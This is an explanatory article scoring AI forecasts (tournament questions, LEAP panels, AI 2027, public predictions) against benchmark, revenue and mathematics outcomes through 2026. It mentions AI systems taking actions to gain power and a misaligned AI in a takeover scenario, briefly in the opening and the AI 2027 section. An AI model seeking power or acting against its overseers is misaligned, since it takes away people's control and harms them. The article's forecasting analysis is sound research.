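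AI researchers are unsure about this argument. Grace and colleagues asked them about 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The median researcher thought only one of these, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. Yet advanced AI might also give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 54% of researchers called this closely related problem very important or among the most important in the field.

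The best objection to the concerned view is that it relies on several steps of theory, and long arguments about the future are usually wrong. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because history contains no examples. Another replied that this probably explains why the concerned group argues as it does, but doesn't make such arguments more reliable. The second reader also thought it a very bad sign that people chosen for their forecasting skill weren't persuaded. But that skill may not extend to AI in 2100, because most of the evidence for it comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years.

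*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. The concerned side could take this as evidence that sceptics don't know the arguments, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry could have come first. The sceptics in the 2023 project studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and barely changed their minds. This was an unusually hard test of whether learning the arguments changes people's views, because these sceptics had already heard and rejected some of them in 2022.

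Both sides' estimates require a lot of confidence, though in different things. The typical sceptic expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, and had to be more than 99.8% sure that it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe by then. The typical concerned participant needed much less certainty, but had to trust a theory that nobody had yet tested on a superhuman system.

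The dispute over these estimates may matter less for policy than it seems. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

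## Whose forecasts have been closer so far?

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, but the people who made them also made shorter-term forecasts, some of which can now be checked. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The leaders of AI companies expected it to improve faster than it did, although their dates were often off by only months.

### The 2022 tournament

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Four were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that AI actually achieved:

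| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised by AI than the superforecasters were, but their forecasts about climate technology were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

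The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their lead on AI may come as much from a general expectation of rapid progress as from any special insight. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

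Open Philanthropy examined an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters there had also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's experts started forecasting in 2025, after seeing ChatGPT and its successors, but their early forecasts were also too low. Most of the outcomes below come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd has been a LEAP panelist since August 2025, so he is assessing his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

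| Measure | LEAP forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
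| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for the 2030 score, and AI passed 90% about four years early. The public's median forecast was even further off, at 50%.

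The programming result is less certain. GPT-5.2's 33% was five correct answers out of 15, and Todd gives a different figure, 53% by the end of 2025. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noted that earlier models had between them already solved three of the 15 problems. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate was anywhere from about 15% to 58% could easily have got five right. Even the bottom of that range, though, is slightly above what the median expert expected for 2026.

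The panelists may have expected too much growth in AI use at work, even though their forecasts again seem too low. The survey gave them a baseline of 2% of working hours assisted by AI in November 2024. That figure was later revised at its source, and LEAP now uses 4.1%. Someone who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 therefore expected the share to double. If the 5.7% figure measures the same thing, the share actually grew by about 40%.

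#### Todd's own forecasts

Todd expected more progress than most panelists but still underestimated it. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a score that AI had beaten a year earlier. Of his five formal forecasts, three had outcomes that fell within his range or seemed likely to, and the other two were much too low. His time horizon forecast of six hours seemed on track in October. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic.

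Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought of gains in test scores as percentage points added, when he should have thought of them as multiples. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the equivalent gain from 10% is to 20%, but he had been expecting something more like 12%.

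He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The tournament supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters, but the most recent LEAP answers don't, since superforecasters gave slightly higher forecasts than experts for time horizons in spring 2026.

### People who expected rapid progress

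A survey of AI enthusiasts did better than LEAP's experts on the tests. The group AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their median forecasts with the results:

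| Measure | Level when they forecast | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55–72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2–24% | 40% | 41% |
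| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Where the table gives two starting levels, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the higher figure includes it.)

The group's forecasts erred in both directions, but the group didn't generally overestimate what AI would be able to do. Its FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, while Todd, one of LEAP's more optimistic panelists, expected a lower score even a year later.

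Their worst error was underestimating revenue. The revenue figure they saw was several months old, but tripling the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI therefore thinks the main cause was that revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, when many people had assumed it would double or triple.

The group's most surprising result is that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher short-term test scores than the others did, but were no more accurate. Those who gave later dates were very slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

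### A famous problem in mathematics

AI researchers' largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

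The researchers' median forecast was 2054, roughly 30 years away, but the breakthrough came within 21 months. Someone can give 2054 as a median and still see some chance of an early breakthrough, so the median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should be. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, their median would imply about a 4% chance of success within 21 months.

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks within 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That would have meant about 2050. After another year of AI progress, the researchers' estimate was later, at 2054, but different people answered each time, so the change may mean nothing.

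LEAP's experts did better, though not well. *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed them between August and September 2025, about a year before the proof. They gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new ideas.

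Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 people. To count, the AI must also work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, so a solution in 2026 doesn't yet prove the forecast wrong.

Surveys of AI researchers haven't always been this inaccurate. In the first AI Impacts survey, 352 researchers predicted in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". A reader therefore can't correct today's surveys just by moving every date earlier.

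### How *AI 2027* did

Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027* and have also done most of the grading. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and gives each measurable prediction a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

The value of the leading AI company, for example, rose at about a third of the pace described in *AI 2027*. The scenario came out in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, and in its story the leading company reaches $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the increase took six months instead of two.

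Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Progress in software repair was much slower than in the scenario, which had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.

The overall pace in February 2026 was about 65%. The authors got this figure by combining predictions of the same kind and then averaging the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging all the predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors considered these more flattering figures less informative, so they used the lower one.

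They have since raised their estimate twice, to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. The table shows what each pace would mean for the most important part of the story, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. It assumes that the same pace continues from April 2025:

| Pace | This part begins | This part ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the story | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
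| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to slow because computing power and staff would grow more slowly in later years. This moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

#### How far to trust the grades

Grading a scenario requires judgement even when its predictions are numbers. The graph of time horizons published with *AI 2027* contained an error and didn't show a path that the forecasting model had produced. Real time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the model at the scenario's speed. The second comparison is a fair test of the model, but readers in 2025 had only the graph.

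The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research depends on estimates of the speedup at both the start and the end of the period. In February the speedup was behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because the estimate for early 2025 had been lowered. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead.

Most of the scenario's descriptions were also on schedule, according to its authors. They had predicted that in 2025 AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, personal assistants would struggle to find users, and coding agents would start to change programmers' work. These are reasonable successes, but they are less precise than the numerical predictions, and someone who disliked the scenario might have graded them more harshly.

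Few outsiders have graded these forecasts. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate, but his 70–90% figure comes from its authors. He checked revenue himself. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. An independent grader would need to choose the measures and the method of averaging before looking at the results.

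The grades also cover only the part of the story that its authors considered well grounded. Nothing that happens by the end of 2026 can show whether AI will go from superhuman coding to superintelligence within a year, or whether a misaligned AI would then behave as the story describes.

### The AI Futures Model's first big miss

The same group's numerical model did worse than its narrative scenario on one important measure, how much AI speeds up progress. In August 2026, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that the speedup by November would be as large as METR's report then implied.

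About one in 25 of the events that good forecasters give a 4% chance should happen. This one is still awkward, because the authors built the model to describe the very process involved and had made the forecast less than three months earlier. They have looked for the cause in the model's inputs and structure but have not reached a firm conclusion.

The model's miss also depends on METR's estimate being accurate. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times instead of 1.7, and the model might have been roughly right.

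If the November estimate holds up, the group's careful revisions made its forecasts less accurate for a while. The rebuilt model corrected real mistakes but moved the date for full coding automation from 2027 to 2031, and within a year the group had returned to 2027. The mistakes in the old model may have been cancelling each other out, so correcting some of them could have made the date less accurate.

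### Forecasts that came too early

People who make bold public predictions have a much worse record than the surveys suggest. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review, includes these examples:

| Who | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months (March 2025) | False |
| Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
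| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 | False |
| An online commentator | With six more months of improvement, the AI agent Manus will replace half of all white-collar jobs | False |

Most of the predictions for 2025 in the review overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard of prominent predictions, has a similar result. By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, which was about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The forecasts that failed include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

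These results seem to contradict Todd, who finds that almost everyone underestimated AI. Much of the difference comes from whose forecasts each source includes. People who expect little to happen next year rarely announce it, so collections of striking predictions contain mostly optimists, as the review acknowledges. Surveys also include people who would never have made a public prediction.

Judging forecasts only as right or wrong also hides how large their errors were. McLau's prediction failed, but AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem only nine months after his deadline. The median AI researcher's date was about 28 years too late. Amodei's prediction about code also missed its deadline but wasn't absurd, since AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, though Anthropic was probably well ahead of most other companies.

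Todd suggests a rule for company leaders' claims. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. The rule fits predictions about what AI can do, but it may not hold for predictions about jobs or for dates many years away. A six-month forecast that takes three times as long is a year late, but a five-year forecast with the same error would be a decade late.

Some of the boldest forecasts can soon be checked. In 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Musk expected AI smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026.

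#### Growth and jobs

AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment. Many people predicted this, including Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while". The effect on employment is slightly less clear, because Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that employers are hiring far fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI.

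Both the panels and the scenario writers expected no large effects so far, so the lack of them doesn't help much in choosing between the two groups. It does count against people who expected AI to replace much of the workforce by now.

### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

The record so far is a reason to expect faster progress on AI tests than LEAP's early medians implied. It provides much less evidence about AGI, growth or catastrophe, partly because there have been so few independent tests of the forecasters.

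The rapid improvement of language models was behind all four AI results from the 2022 tournament, so counting them as independent overstates the evidence for the experts. Multiplying each group's probabilities together makes the four results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Treating them as a single typical result reduces the ratio to about three. LEAP's misses on mathematics and programming probably share a cause too.

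The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the tournament's more accurate forecasters had different views about the long term. It divided participants into four groups by their short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so a reader can't use these scores to decide between an estimate of 0.38% and one of 3% for extinction from AI. However, most of the scored questions were not about AI, so the check might have missed a link between accuracy on AI questions and estimates of AI risk.

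Two people can also agree about every test score and disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. They differ mainly in how much progress towards replacing human workers they infer from good scores. An AI can beat human experts on RE-Bench, for example, without being able to do their job, because RE-Bench has clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge amounts of existing code and many tasks at once.

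#### From test scores to the economy

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI is becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect transformative AI soon, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, except on revenue. Customers paid AI companies far more than even the enthusiasts had expected, which is hard to explain if the products weren't useful.

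Revenue is a poor guide to whether AI is transforming the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, which is about 0.3% of American output, and some of it came from abroad. A forecaster can misjudge revenue by a factor of two and still predict economic growth to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Mathematics is a more extreme example of the same problem. Forecasts of AI's mathematical abilities were very wrong, but those of its economic effects in mathematics have not yet been wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, although he has no doubt that some of the ideas will become useful once people understand them.

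That is not enough reason to dismiss the proofs, though. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem as a sign that it was time to panic. He objects to people who now call such results unsurprising and name a new test. Anyone who had thought the problem would need human-level insight should now either expect AGI sooner or explain why the test was a bad one.

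Nobody has measured how far skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to unusual questions. Alexander raises this problem about AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on standard questions, but it applies to humans too. Better evidence is due in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions will have answers. These include labor force participation in rich countries, the share of American output that comes from software and information services, and whether Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists.
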